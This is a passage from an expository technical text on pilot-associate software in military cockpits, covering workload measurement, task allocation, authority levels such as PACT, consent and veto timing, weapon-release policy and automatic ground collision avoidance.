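Other signals have weaknesses too. In Rauffet's experiments with a simulated swarm of drones, pupil size responded to changes in task difficulty but variation in heart rate did not. But pupils also react to light, which changes constantly in a cockpit. When his team recorded fighter pilots in a simulator, they left skin conductance out of the analysis because it was too noisy, probably because of movement.

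Rauffet also compared software trained on a group with software trained on each person. The best group version distinguished two levels of effort with 83% accuracy when tested on four people outside the training group, while the individual versions averaged 91%. The group version recognised 96% of the high-effort periods but only 55% of the low-effort ones, so an associate using it would treat nearly half of the low-effort periods as high-effort. Individual training reduces the problem, but every pilot then has to provide calibration data, and the calibration may not hold on another day.

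### Asking the pilot

The standard way to ask pilots about workload is the NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, a questionnaire published by Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland in 1988. After a task, the pilot rates six things: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, his own performance, effort and frustration. In the full version he then compares the six in pairs and picks the one in each pair that contributed more to the workload. There are 15 pairs. If rᵢ is the rating on scale i and wᵢ the number of times the pilot picked it,

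workload = Σ wᵢrᵢ / 15.

Many researchers skip the comparisons and simply average the six ratings.

The questionnaire suits evaluation because it is cheap, works in any aircraft and measures how hard the work felt. In the light-aircraft study, mean scores of 2.56 for watching and 6.7 for flying confirmed that the two circuits differed as intended. However, a pilot's rating depends on his memory and on how he uses the scale. *Methods and Measures to Evaluate Technologies that Influence Aviator Decision Making*, a 2022 report for the US Army by Roth, Klein and colleagues, therefore recommends combining several kinds of measure.

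The score comes too late for live control. It also summarises a whole period, so it can hide a twenty-second overload in an otherwise easy flight, and it doesn't show which task caused the overload. Asking more often would interrupt the pilot when he is least able to answer. In the drone experiments, Rauffet used a shorter rating scale that appeared every 90 seconds. This was often enough to check his automatic estimate but not to catch a brief peak, and the ratings correlated only moderately with the estimate (0.53).

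### When help lowers the reading

Even if an associate system measures workload perfectly, it can withdraw help that the pilot still needs, because the help itself lowers his workload. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the software helps whenever measured workload is above 7. The pilot's tasks put him at 8, and the help brings him down to 5. The software then withdraws the help, his workload returns to 8, and the cycle repeats even though the mission hasn't changed.

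In general, let L be the workload without help, h the amount by which help reduces it and T the threshold. The system will keep switching help on and off if L is above T but L − h is below it. One remedy is to use a lower threshold for withdrawing help than for starting it. If the gap between the thresholds is at least h, a steady workload cannot cause this switching. In the example, help would start above 7 and stop below 4. But h varies with the task and the pilot, and if the gap is too wide, help will continue after the pilot could have taken the work back.

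A task-based system can also estimate what the workload would be without its help, because it tracks which task it has taken over and can add that task's demand vector back in. It can then base the decision on the unaided workload of 8 instead of the current 5. An EEG or heart sensor cannot supply this estimate because it measures only the pilot's present state.

People also adapt to the help they receive. In Rauffet's study, measured workload triggered assistance for drone operators. The operators detected more vehicles, but each detection gave them more to do, and their average workload did not fall. A controller that used only the workload reading could have classified useful help as a failure.

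## How tasks are divided and help is given

When an associate finds that a pilot is overloaded, it can make the pilot's task easier, pass the task to the other pilot or carry it out itself. The American helicopter programme planned to choose between these options by scoring each one. The Munich researchers' associate applies a short series of tests that keep it out of the crew's work for as long as possible. Other designers leave the choice to the crew.

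### Scoring the possible arrangements

In the Rotorcraft Pilot's Associate, the pilots approve in advance which combinations of people and software may carry out each task. For a sighting report, which the Army calls a spot report, Miller lists three: the copilot alone, the software with the copilot's final approval, or the software alone. The pilots can also mark one combination as strongly preferred, but the software may still choose another approved combination if the benefit is large enough. A crew that never wants the software to send reports unsupervised therefore has to leave "software alone" off the list.

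Whenever the set of active tasks changes, the Cockpit Information Manager first picks a permitted combination for each task that has not yet started. It then looks up what information each person will need, in order of importance, and finds symbols, tones and display space to convey it. Next it estimates each pilot's workload under this arrangement. Finally it scores the arrangement, counting workload, unmet information needs, departures from what the pilots expect, and changes to the displays, since a pilot has to search again for anything that has moved.

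Here is how the score might work for the spot report. The numbers are invented, and a lower total is better.

| Who makes the report | Copilot's workload | Departure from preference | Display changes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot alone | 7 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Software, with copilot's approval | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Software alone | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

The software would draft the report and ask the copilot to approve it. If he had little else to do, writing the report might count as only 2 and approving it as 1. The totals would then be 2, 3 and 5, and he would write it himself, which he prefers.

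These choices affect one another. If the copilot writes the report, he may need a communications page, which could displace a page he needs for another task. So if time permits, the software revises its choices, scores the new arrangement and keeps whichever scores better. When time runs out, it sends the best arrangement it has found to the cockpit. The crew gets a usable arrangement quickly, though it may not be the best possible.

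Boeing did not have the time or money to include task allocation in the 1998 simulator tests, so any help those pilots got from the associate did not come from this method of dividing tasks.

### Managing information and taking over work

The pilots in those tests did try the software's display management. Each had three main displays, and the software chose their pages, the symbols on each page, the position of pop-up windows, and the area and scale of the map. The designers expected automatic page selection to speed up the work and reduce button presses and forgotten steps.

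With this kind of help, the pilot still does the task but spends less effort finding what he needs. It also has drawbacks. For example, the window for accepting a new route normally appears at the lower right of the map. If important targets are there, the software moves the window, so the pilot can see the targets but has to look for the window. After the tests, Miller listed more predictable window positions and finer control of the map among the improvements needed. Pilots could turn off any of these functions on a page called TAILOR, before or during the mission.

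Miller and Dorneich compare associates with "augmented cognition" systems, which respond mainly to measurements of the user's brain and body. Those systems almost always changed only the display. Associates could also take over work by operating communications, sensors, flight systems and even weapons, if the pilot allowed it.

When the software does a task itself, a mistake can do more harm than a wrong display page, but the software can also save the pilot more work, because he no longer has to do the task. He still needs to know that the software has done it, or he may repeat it or assume the software did something it didn't.

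### The Munich rules of restraint

Brand and Schulte's basic rule, by contrast, is to let the crew work without interference for as long as possible. Like CAMA, their associate first directs the crew's attention to the most important task, then simplifies the situation if they still cannot cope. A further rule permits it to take over a task as a last resort, if the crew cannot do it and the consequences of failure would be too serious.

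Three kinds of event can start the process: a task the crew has neglected, a predicted workload peak, or a critical event such as a system failure or a new threat. The software identifies the task that would solve the problem and checks whether the crew is already working on it. It then estimates whether they could manage it alongside their other tasks. If they could not, it assesses how serious failure would be.

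| Is the crew working on it? | Can they manage it with their other tasks? | Risk if it goes wrong | What the software does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Any | Nothing |
| No | Yes | Any | Draws attention to the task |
| Yes or no | No | Moderate or low | Simplifies the situation |
| Yes or no | No | High or extreme | May take over the task |

The software draws attention by opening a message box on the displays and highlighting the objects concerned. It can simplify the situation by adding a button to the box that carries out a proposed solution with one press. The pilot can trigger the same function from the control stick, without reaching for the display. The software can also raise the level of automation of another system, such as the mission planner. If it takes over a task, a synthetic voice announces this and the task appears in a list on the display.

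All of these tests applied to the unfinished checklist from the simulated take-off. Besides the approaching troops, the pilot had to deal with a route that turned sharply north and a load so heavy that he had to exceed the helicopter's continuous power limit to take off. Two of the three checklist items were still open. The third, the landing lights, needed no action because he had never switched them on.

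The software first compared the checklist with what the pilot was doing and found that he was busy with the take-off and the map instead. He was already overloaded and could not take on another task, which ruled out a simple reminder. The electronic warfare system would stay off until somebody completed the checklist. With enemy troops nearby, the risk was high enough for the software to take over.

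The software then searched the plan for tasks whose level of automation it could change. It switched the checklist, which had three levels, from manual to fully automatic. The pilot later rated the intervention favourably, but he still had to fly the heavy helicopter and find his place on the map, the tasks that had overloaded him.

By the same tests, a pilot who forgot the checklist on a quiet flight would get only a reminder. If he were overloaded but not in great danger, the software could offer him a button or a higher level of automation.

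Simplifying a task can differ only slightly from taking it over. When the commander in another mission forgot to have part of the route scouted, the associate simplified his planning by instructing the mission planner to propose the missing task. But the unscouted stretch lay directly ahead of the helicopter, so the associate also accepted the proposal for him, leaving him no decision to make.

Brand and Schulte chose restraint to keep the crew involved and prevent them from relying on the software too much, but this means help may come very late. In some of their simulated flights, the associate lowered the landing gear at the last moment before touchdown. This saved the helicopter but would have left the crew almost no time to correct a mistake by the software. Brand and Schulte suggest announcing changes in the division of tasks beforehand.

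### Who adjusts the automation

The Munich system uses adaptive automation, which adjusts its own share of the work. With adaptable automation, the crew adjusts that share. *Optimizing Adaptive Automation in Aviation* (Vogl, D'Alessandro and colleagues, 2024), a review for the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory, contrasts both with static automation, such as an autopilot that keeps the same share until the pilot changes its mode.

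One argument for adaptable automation is that a pilot who assigns a task knows who is doing it. Miller and Parasuraman, in *Designing for Flexible Interaction Between Humans and Automation*, argue that adaptable automation can improve situation awareness and performance, and balance workload better. Vogl and colleagues reply that adjusting the automation is itself a task for pilots who may already have too much to do.

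In the checklist episode, the pilot could not delegate a task he had forgotten, however easy the controls were to use. Adaptable automation can relieve a pilot who knows he needs help, but it cannot by itself correct a lapse of attention.

Adaptive automation can step in without waiting for the pilot to notice that he needs help, and it can return work to keep him engaged when he has too little to do. *Teaming With Technology* (Johnson, 2025) combined experiments from settings relevant to industry and found that adaptive automation reliably reduced workload and moderately improved performance. But it warns that switching based on the operator's performance can erode trust and narrow attention if the switching is badly timed or hard to understand.

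It is uncertain how far these findings apply to aircraft. Vogl and colleagues selected 133 aviation papers for full review, but only 13 applied adaptive automation. Most of the rest were literature reviews, design specifications or discussions of what such systems might do.

Giving users more choice does not always help. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues found that people used automation no more accurately when they could choose how much it revealed about its workings than when the setting was fixed. This is limited evidence against adaptable automation, because choosing how much information to see is different from choosing whether the person or the machine does a task.

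A cockpit can combine the two approaches. In the American helicopter, the pilots decide on the ground, where they have time to think, which combinations are acceptable. The software then chooses among them during the mission. But the pilots have to foresee which help they will want, and a preference that seemed sensible at the briefing may not suit the fight that follows.

### Delegation by named plays

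When a pilot has to delegate during a mission, a shared vocabulary can make it quicker. Miller and Parasuraman base their model on a sports team's playbook. A coach calls a play by name, and the players know the general plan and work out the details. To do the same, software needs to share a task model with the person giving the orders, one that breaks large tasks into smaller ones.

Miller, in *Delegation Architectures*, sets out five ways of instructing a subordinate:

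- give a goal to achieve
- give a plan to follow
- name actions or situations to avoid
- name actions or situations that the plan must include
- state priorities for choosing between outcomes

A single instruction to the software can combine a plan, a requirement and a prohibition, as in "Fly an airfield-denial mission, use this meeting point and stay out of that valley." An order to destroy the airfield gives only the goal and leaves the software to find a plan.

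Miller's example is a prototype for planning uncrewed combat aircraft missions from the ground. The operator selects "Airfield Denial", a mission to stop the enemy using an airfield. In the software, this mission already includes flying in, attacking and flying out, and perhaps suppressing air defences. The operator must add a target, a home base, a staging point and a rendezvous point, and can then press "Finish Plan" to leave the rest to the planning software.

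He can also open any part of the play and give more detailed orders, such as telling the aircraft to fly in formation instead of dispersed. The software reports when the orders cannot be carried out, perhaps because the target is too far away for the available fuel. A workable plan for several aircraft could be made in as few as five selections.

Miller argues that operators save more work when they delegate more authority. But the software has to adjust plays to the situation, for example by recognising that it can skip the take-off if an aircraft is already in the air. Miller described this kind of adjustment as a challenge still to be solved for use during a mission.

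Someone also has to write the plays, and the pilot has to remember what each one includes. A short menu is easier to learn but covers fewer situations. Using plays may be worthwhile for familiar work, and military crews already train with named procedures. It is less promising when something unexpected matches no play, because the pilot may then have to build the instruction piece by piece.

### Showing the crew their workload

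The Crew Workload Manager leaves even more to the crew. It shows both pilots' workload as low, medium or high, with a five-minute history, and alerts them when one pilot's workload is high and the other's is low. It recommends sharing tasks, but the pilots decide whether to do so.

Dorneich, Passinger and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluation of the Display of Cognitive State Feedback*, explain why two trained pilots might need such a display. A busy pilot may not notice that the other is overloaded, because watching a colleague also takes attention. Some pilots are reluctant to admit they need help, particularly where rank or company culture discourages it. A display can show that one pilot is overloaded without either having to accuse the other of falling behind.

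They tested the idea with six men in an airliner simulator, only one of whom had a pilot's licence. Each man's partner was secretly a member of the research team. Each pair handled five simple tasks: watching lights, correcting dials, keeping a symbol centred, managing fuel and answering radio calls. The partners could pass only the radio task to each other.

In each 15-minute trial, the workload became unbalanced five times, and four of these periods counted towards the results. If the participant did nothing for 60 seconds, the partner offered or asked for help. The display reduced the average time spent unbalanced from 190 to 125 seconds under one initial division of tasks, and from 212 to 161 seconds under the other. Correct requests to share the radio rose from 2.17 to 3.67 per trial, out of a possible four. Performance on the five tasks did not change significantly.

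Unnecessary or mistaken requests also rose, from 0.92 to 1.33 per trial. The increase was not statistically significant, although the paper's discussion calls it significant at one point. With six participants, the experiment could easily have missed a real increase.

The evidence on how hard the work felt is contradictory. Dorneich and colleagues report that participants ranked the trials without the display as more demanding. But they also say that rank 1 meant the highest workload, and those trials received average ranks of 3.0 and 3.2, against 1.8 and 2.0 with the display. Read literally, these ranks mean that the trials with the display were more demanding, so either the scale or the conclusion must be wrong.

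Every participant also worked first without the display and then with it, so practice may explain some of the improvement, even though they had trained in the tasks for an hour beforehand. More importantly, the display showed the workload level that the researchers had programmed into the tasks, not a measurement of anyone's actual workload. This made it far more reliable than any current sensor is likely to be in flight. The experiment therefore tested whether people would use good information about workload, and found that they did.

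Dorneich and colleagues give reasons for not letting software redistribute tasks automatically. Crews might follow a wrong assessment without questioning it, rely on the system too much and lose skills over time. A crew also knows things that the display does not show, such as that the less busy pilot is about to start an approach. The drawback of leaving the decision to the crew is that the pilots must look at the display, agree on a change and make it while at least one of them is overloaded. If both are overloaded, moving tasks between them will not help, and either the software must take on some work or the mission must become simpler.

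### Two people in the cockpit

The experiment used the radio because a person could take it over with almost no preparation. Many cockpit tasks need an explanation first. Suppose a task adds d to the workload of whoever does it, and the conversation needed to hand it over adds c to each pilot's workload while it lasts. Ignoring conflicts with their other tasks, during the conversation the first pilot's workload falls by d − c, the second's rises by d + c, and their combined workload rises by 2c. The handover may still be worthwhile if the second pilot has capacity to spare. But if c is larger than d, the first pilot's workload also rises until the conversation ends.

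Work can also move between pilots without a formal handover. Brand and Schulte explain that in a conventional two-seat transport helicopter, the commander manages the mission, the other pilot flies and navigates, and both handle communications and aircraft systems. When the commander also directs uncrewed aircraft, he has less attention for the helicopter, so the other pilot takes on more of its operation. An associate that monitored only the commander could rate this as a success even while the other pilot became overloaded.

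Cahill, Callari and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Automation and the Third Pilot*, propose treating the whole airliner cockpit as one team. Their system would monitor the state of both pilots and the automation, work out what the flight requires, and divide the tasks among them. It could then detect when relieving one pilot would burden the other, but the software would have to estimate both pilots' workload and every task's demands correctly.

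Even a well-balanced crew can lose its shared picture of the situation. When the copilot reports an enemy vehicle by voice, the pilot flying may overhear its position. Software that sends the report silently over a data link saves the copilot some work, but the pilot flying may not learn what was reported. Display management can have a similar effect. If the software removes the route from the copilot's map to make room for threats, a position described as "just left of the route" may be clear to the pilot flying but useless to the copilot.

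Vogl and colleagues recommend that adaptive systems include tools for monitoring teamwork and supporting communication between crew members. The Munich associate's spoken announcement is a simple example, because it lets both pilots hear that the associate has taken over a task. But the announcement can interrupt their conversation or a radio call, so for less urgent tasks an entry in the list on the display may be enough, provided both pilots look at it.

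## Who may decide: authority agreed with the pilot

When the Munich associate takes over a task, a synthetic voice tells the crew. Whether the software had the right to act depends on what somebody agreed to beforehand, not on the announcement. That right is called authority, and it is separate from ability, responsibility and control (actually operating the equipment). In an ordinary cockpit the pilot usually has all four, so nobody needs to separate them.

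Ability, authority, control and responsibility can be separated within seconds, as in a scenario that Taylor and colleagues adapted from a demonstration of Britain's Cognitive Cockpit. A lone strike jet is leaving its target at 450 knots, 100 to 300 feet above the ground, when the radar of a mobile missile launcher picks it up. The software works out an evasive turn. It has the ability to fly such a manoeuvre, and starts one shortly afterwards, but it has authority only to suggest this one. It also has authority to release chaff, reflective material that confuses radar, but cannot do so because the chaff system fails. Then a missile approaches, and the software fires flares by itself while the pilot is looking down, trying to restart the chaff system. He does not control the flares, but if the flares start a fire on the ground, he or his commanders will be responsible.

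Taylor and colleagues use "responsibility" differently. They write that the pilot keeps authority while delegating "responsibility for the performance of tasks" to the computer. Here the word means having a job to do, which a computer can fail at, although it cannot be tried in court for failing.

Orders and the rules of engagement limit the pilot's own authority too. They determine what he may attack, and he cannot give the software permission to fire at a target he is not allowed to attack.

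### Six levels of authority

In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank of MIT, who were studying remotely operated undersea vehicles, published a scale with ten levels of automation. In its usual form, the person does everything at level 1. The computer offers a full set of options at level 2, a short list at level 3, and a single suggestion at level 4. At level 5 it acts if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to stop it before it acts. From level 7 it acts without waiting for the person. It always informs the person afterward at level 7, does so only if asked at level 8, and does so only if it decides to at level 9. At level 10 it ignores the person.

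The Cognitive Cockpit team wanted a scheme that a pilot could use in flight. Their scheme, Pilot Authorisation and Control of Tasks (PACT), has six levels. Four of them are labelled with terms that armies use for the support one unit gives another.

| Level | Name | What the computer may do | What the pilot retains | Information for the pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Commanded | Nothing by itself | Full authority | None needed, since he does the task |
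| 1 | At Call | Advise, if he asks | Full authority | Advice on request |
| 2 | Advisory | Advise without being asked | Accepting the advice | Advice beforehand |
| 3 | In Support | Advise, and act if he authorises it | Accepting the advice and authorising the action | Advice beforehand, feedback on the action, warning of failure |
| 4 | Direct Support | Act as advised unless he revokes it | Revoking the action | Feedback on the action, warning of failure |
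| 5 | Automatic | Act with full autonomy | Interrupting | Warning of failure; other feedback only if required |

Levels 1 to 4 form the "assisted" mode. At level 3, consent, the system acts only after the pilot approves. At level 4, veto, it acts unless he stops it. Level 5 is full delegation, though the pilot can still intervene. In the scenario, he interrupts the automatic evasive manoeuvre with his own last-ditch turn.

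The right-hand column shows that as the computer's authority rises, the pilot eventually receives less information about what it is doing. The pilot then has less to read, but at level 5 may know only that nothing has failed.

### How the pilot sets the levels

The pilot sets a level for each task or group of related tasks, so one aircraft can operate at several levels at once. Taylor and colleagues call this "contractual autonomy", taking the word "contract" from aircrew in cooperative air defence. The pilot can keep his preferred default settings, choose others while planning the flight, or change them in the air with the controls on the throttle and stick, a touch screen or his voice. He can also agree to rules that let the software change a level under particular conditions.

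The rule for chaff is one example. The default is level 5, so the software releases chaff without asking. If less than 30% of the chaff remains, the contract permits a drop, but only to level 4, 2 or 0. The pilot can look up the conditions behind each change. The pilot may want a say when chaff is nearly gone because a wasted release matters more then.

The response to the first launcher uses four levels. The software needs the pilot's consent to jam the launcher's radar (level 3) but may stop the jamming by itself (level 5). It only advises on the turn (level 2), and it needs consent to launch a decoy (level 3). Chaff starts at level 5 and drops to 4 partway through. Later, the software infers that the pilot is under strain and raises electronic countermeasures from level 3 to 4. It also lowers missile-avoidance manoeuvres from 3 to 2 because the aircraft is short of fuel. The pilot agreed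 to such changes during planning. He can ask for the reason, and the displays show "Reduced pilot capacity".

A Royal Air Force test pilot flew the scenario repeatedly and successfully, which showed that one expert could work with PACT in a mission its designers had written. Taylor and colleagues do not report how he or anyone else managed the same mission without PACT, so the demonstration cannot show how much PACT reduced workload.

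In flight, the pilot has to remember what he agreed on the ground. Ten tasks with only two possible levels each can combine in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways. He needs to know the current level of whichever task suddenly matters, though he doesn't need to remember every combination.

### One missile, three arrangements

Suppose a sensor warns of a missile six seconds before impact, and a countermeasure must leave the aircraft at least two seconds before impact to work. That gives the pilot and software four seconds. The times below are invented and assume the pilot needs 2.5 seconds to notice a prompt, judge it and press a button.

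| | Consent | Veto | Full delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software identifies the missile and picks a response | 0.5 s | 0.5 s | 0.5 s |
| Wait for the pilot | 2.5 s | 2.0 s | none |
| Dispenser operates | 0.5 s | 0.5 s | 0.5 s |
| Countermeasure leaves after | 3.5 s | 3.0 s | 1.0 s |
| Time to spare | 0.5 s | 1.0 s | 3.0 s |
| If the pilot does nothing | No release | Release | Release |

Asking for the pilot's consent works here, but with little time to spare. If he finishes a sentence on the radio first and takes 3.5 seconds to respond, the countermeasure leaves the aircraft half a second too late. Even when he is quick enough, responding takes 2.5 seconds of his attention while he is trying to avoid both the ground and the missile. At 450 knots, the jet travels about 580 metres in that time.

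With a veto, the pilot does not have to respond when he agrees. But this pilot needs 2.5 seconds to use it and the window closes after 2, so he cannot stop a release he disagrees with, and his authority over it is only nominal. Extending the window to 3 seconds would let him stop the release, but would leave no time to spare.

In general, let T be the time from the warning to the last useful release, s the time that software and dispenser need, h the pilot's response time and v the length of the veto window. Consent works only if

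h ≤ T − s.

A veto gives the pilot a real choice only if

h ≤ v ≤ T − s.

So a veto never allows the pilot more time than consent does. If he is late or silent, the system releases the countermeasure under a veto but not under consent. Silence should lead to a release if failing to counter a real missile is much worse than wasting a countermeasure. The same comparison set the threshold for acting on an inferred intention.

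This can mislead a pilot when tasks are at different levels. In the British scenario, jamming is at level 3, so if he ignores the offer to jam, it expires and nothing happens. A few seconds later he gets the message "About to chaff". Chaff is at level 4, so if he ignores this message, the system releases the chaff. A pilot who has lost track of the levels could easily mistake the second message for another request.

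A veto also takes up the pilot's time, which the table leaves out, because he has to check the actions he agrees with to catch any he doesn't. Suppose the software announces 20 actions during a flight. Checking each one for 2 seconds would take him 40 seconds, while approving each one at 2.5 seconds would take 50. The veto therefore saves him little time unless he stops checking, and then it no longer protects him. He may not notice that he has stopped, because he leaves the veto unused both when he agrees with an action and when he misses it.

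A veto works better for actions that can be undone, or where a mistake does little harm. If the pilot misses the chance to veto jamming, he can switch it off a second later. But chaff cannot be recovered once released, so the message "Chaff deployed" comes too late for him to stop that release. Full delegation leaves the most time to spare, enough here for a second release if the first does not work, but each false alarm uses up chaff before the pilot can object.

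### Are levels the right way to describe it?

Jeffrey Bradshaw, Robert Hoffman and colleagues criticize scales like these in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (2013), arguing that autonomy is not a single quantity that a machine has more or less of. A level number also leaves out how the people and the machine depend on one another while they work.

Under PACT, each task in a plan can have a sensible level even though nobody has set a level for the combination. In the scenario, the plan against the launcher combines jamming, a turn and chaff. If the pilot misses the advice to turn, the software at level 4 can still release the chaff, which may do much less good without the turn. A single number can also hide an important decision. At level 2 the software only advises, but it chooses which threats to mention, so the pilot's power to reject advice gives him no control over the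 threats it leaves out.

Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens had partly answered this in 2000 by splitting automation into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each stage can have its own level of automation. This describes a cockpit more accurately, but it gives the pilot more settings to keep track of.

Mica Endsley, who has studied situation awareness for decades, defended such scales in *Level of Automation Forms a Key Aspect of Autonomy Design* (2018). Whatever they call it, designers have to choose how much the machine will do, and experiments have found that this choice affects workload, awareness and people's ability to recover from failures. A pilot also needs to know quickly what the software may do next, and six level names on a display, though crude, let him read this in a second.

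Both sides have a point, because a scale can list permissions without explaining teamwork. PACT seems sound as a list of permissions, but it is much less helpful for working out who notices that the turn has not happened.

### Partner or subordinate

Pilots and engineers have argued about the machine's status since the first programmes. After American researchers presented the idea of an electronic crew member in Britain in 1987, audiences asked whether the pilot was always in charge, whether the two could be a team, and why anybody needed a pilot at all. Taylor and Reising (1995) recount this in *The Human-Electronic Crew*, from the proceedings of a 1994 workshop that grew out of those questions. The aircrew at the workshop did not want to become "tag along button pushers", but they did not object to an electronic crew member so long as it gave them no surprises and they were always in charge.

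In the keynote address, Group Captain G. A. Miller of the Royal Air Force gave two reasons for keeping aircrew in command. Nobody had a model of human intelligence good enough to build its equivalent, and computers lacked the ingenuity to devise new responses to unexpected situations. Both reasons depend on the limits of machines, so they weaken as machines improve. Miller and Dorneich instead base the pilot's final authority on his responsibility, which a more capable machine does not change.

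The pilot can authorise an action before take-off, during the mission, or immediately before the software carries it out, so he need not approve every action as it comes up. The software can release chaff unsupervised and still be acting on the pilot's authority, because he set how much it may do on its own. But the associate programmes sought this authorisation only "whenever feasible", which leaves open what the software should do when the pilot has agreed to nothing and cannot answer.

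Reiner Onken and Axel Schulte of the university in Munich instead want a partner that pursues the mission's objective alongside the pilot and acts on its own initiative. As Brand and Schulte summarise the argument, a pilot using conventional automation gives the machine a limited job, monitors it and corrects it, but he alone pursues the purpose of the whole mission. If he makes a mistake about that purpose, a machine designed only for its own job cannot detect it. An autopilot, for example, will accurately follow a route to the wrong valley. Onken and Schulte's associate could detect the unscouted stretch of route in the earlier example only because it had information about what the mission required, which a route planner waiting for orders would lack.

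The two positions are closer than the words "partner" and "subordinate" suggest. A human copilot ranks below the captain but is supposed to know where the flight is going and speak up when the captain makes a mistake. Catching errors requires knowledge of the goal and permission to take the initiative, but not equal authority. Miller and Riley's 1994 definition already described a machine that is subordinate but takes initiative and handles a full range of tasks.

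The two approaches differ most when the pilot does not respond. Under Brand and Schulte's last-resort rule, the software determines whether the conditions for taking over a task are met. Under PACT, it would also need a contract for that task, so if the pilot had left the checklist at level 2, it would only give advice. Brand and Schulte's rule helps in a case the crew never considered, but the software can be wrong about the objective as well as about the crew. If a commander changes the mission by radio and nobody updates the software, a system designed as a partner will keep pursuing the old goal and can do more damage than one designed as a subordinate with a narrow job.

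In *Human-Centered AI* (2022), the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman argues that designers should stop treating computers as teammates and instead build powerful tools that people control. Unlike a human crew member, software doesn't share the danger of the flight and can't accept blame. A pilot who thinks of it as a colleague may credit it with common sense it doesn't have.

Gary Klein, David Woods and colleagues had already described teamwork in a way that avoids some of this, in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player"* (2004). They ask whether each party can predict and redirect the other's actions and maintain a shared understanding of the work. Engineers can test a machine for these abilities without assuming that it cares about the outcome. On this view, "teammate" is a design standard that most software falls well short of.

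Miller and Dorneich report mixed experience with treating the associate as a person. They warn that an animated face can lead users to expect abilities the system lacks, which can be disastrous in a dangerous job. Most programmes avoided openly personifying the associate, generally because pilots would not have accepted it. Yet thinking of it as a single entity with knowledge and intentions may have helped developers fit its parts together and helped users understand its behaviour. The idea is therefore more useful for design than for the cockpit display, where the pilot mainly needs to know what the software can do and is allowed to do.

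### Who may release a weapon

Chaff and flares protect the aircraft without attacking anybody, but weapon release is subject to further rules. Writers often confuse the legal requirements in these rules with government policy.

Miller and Dorneich wrote that the laws of war oblige a human "to make final authorization decisions about the use of force". No treaty contains that rule in those terms. The main written rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, agreed in 1977. Britain and Germany are parties to it. The United States is not, but accepts that it must distinguish military targets from civilians and avoid excessive civilian harm. Under Article 57, people who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and must refrain from attacking if they expect the civilian harm to be excessive compared with the military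 advantage. If it becomes clear that the target is not military, the attackers must cancel or suspend the attack.

These duties fall on people, so a commander cannot escape them by letting software choose the target. The duty to call off an attack also counts against any design that gives the crew no way to stop one. But governments and lawyers disagree about how much further the rules go. The International Committee of the Red Cross holds that existing law requires human judgement about the circumstances of each attack, and it wants a new treaty to make the limits explicit. The US government holds that the law binds people and does not prohibit autonomy in weapons as such. Miller and Dorneich's sentence is at best one side of this argument, in a stricter form than many lawyers would defend.

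The better-known American rule is a policy, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. Its January 2023 version requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that the phrase has lacked a clear definition. The directive does not require a person to approve every shot.

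It classifies weapons by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets or groups of targets that an operator has selected, even if software finds them, ranks them or times the shot. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator, even if an operator supervises it and can stop it. An associate that could choose a vehicle and fire at it would presumably count as semi-autonomous at PACT level 3, where the pilot approves that particular target. At level 4 it would count as autonomous, although the pilot has a veto. If the pilot picked the vehicle and left only the moment of firing to the software, it would again be semi-autonomous.

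Senior officials must approve autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, with some exceptions. One exception covers supervised systems that defend a crewed platform against sudden or massed attacks by objects such as missiles. Such attacks leave little time for consent, and the policy allows for that.

The 2023 text may soon be replaced, if it hasn't been already. A department can revise its own directive far more easily than states can amend a treaty. On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to issue an update and ordered yearly reviews after that. *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), a client note from the law firm Crowell & Moring, suggests that the update could signal a major change in policy on autonomous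 weapons.

Congress may turn part of the policy into law. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee put the human-judgement requirement into its draft of the annual defence act. According to the Arms Control Association, operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene or shut it down, and take manual control through a fail-safe. The system would also have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets, which should be easier for an associate with readable rules than for one that learned from examples. The draft would ban using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. As of mid-November, Congress still had to negotiate and pass the final act, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

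Military doctrine, which guides how commanders plan and fight, is a separate matter. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story from June 2026, describes revised American guidance on choosing targets. It contrasts current practice, in which "a human initiates actions", with future systems in which AI initiates them and humans monitor. In a cockpit, this would be a move from consent towards veto, and the pilot would have to monitor the system to know when to intervene. A Pentagon official replied that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". That is an assurance about practice, and neither Directive 3000.09 nor the law of armed conflict contains a general rule in those words. A pilot's right to approve each shot therefore depends largely on policy, his rules of engagement and how the designers built the cockpit. The same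 distinctions apply to weapons on uncrewed aircraft he commands.

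## When automation acts without or against the pilot

Consent and veto both require a pilot who can respond. A fighter pilot who pulls too hard in a turn can pass out as blood drains from the brain. In cloud or at night, the pilot's inner ear can give a false sense of which way is up (spatial disorientation). Either can lead to controlled flight into terrain, in which a working aircraft hits the ground. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design for Pre-Block 40 F-16 Configurations* (Griffin, Turner and colleagues, 2012) attributes a quarter of the US Air Force's fighter losses over forty years to such accidents.

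The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control of the aircraft without the pilot's approval. It is the clearest working example of a machine overriding a pilot, though it is not an associate, because it does only one job and does not follow a mission.

### From the map to the pull-up

Griffin and colleagues describe a cycle that the software repeats continually in flight:

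1. It places the aircraft's position on a digital map of ground heights.
2. It predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began immediately, with a roll to wings level and then a pull-up at 5 g, five times the force of gravity.
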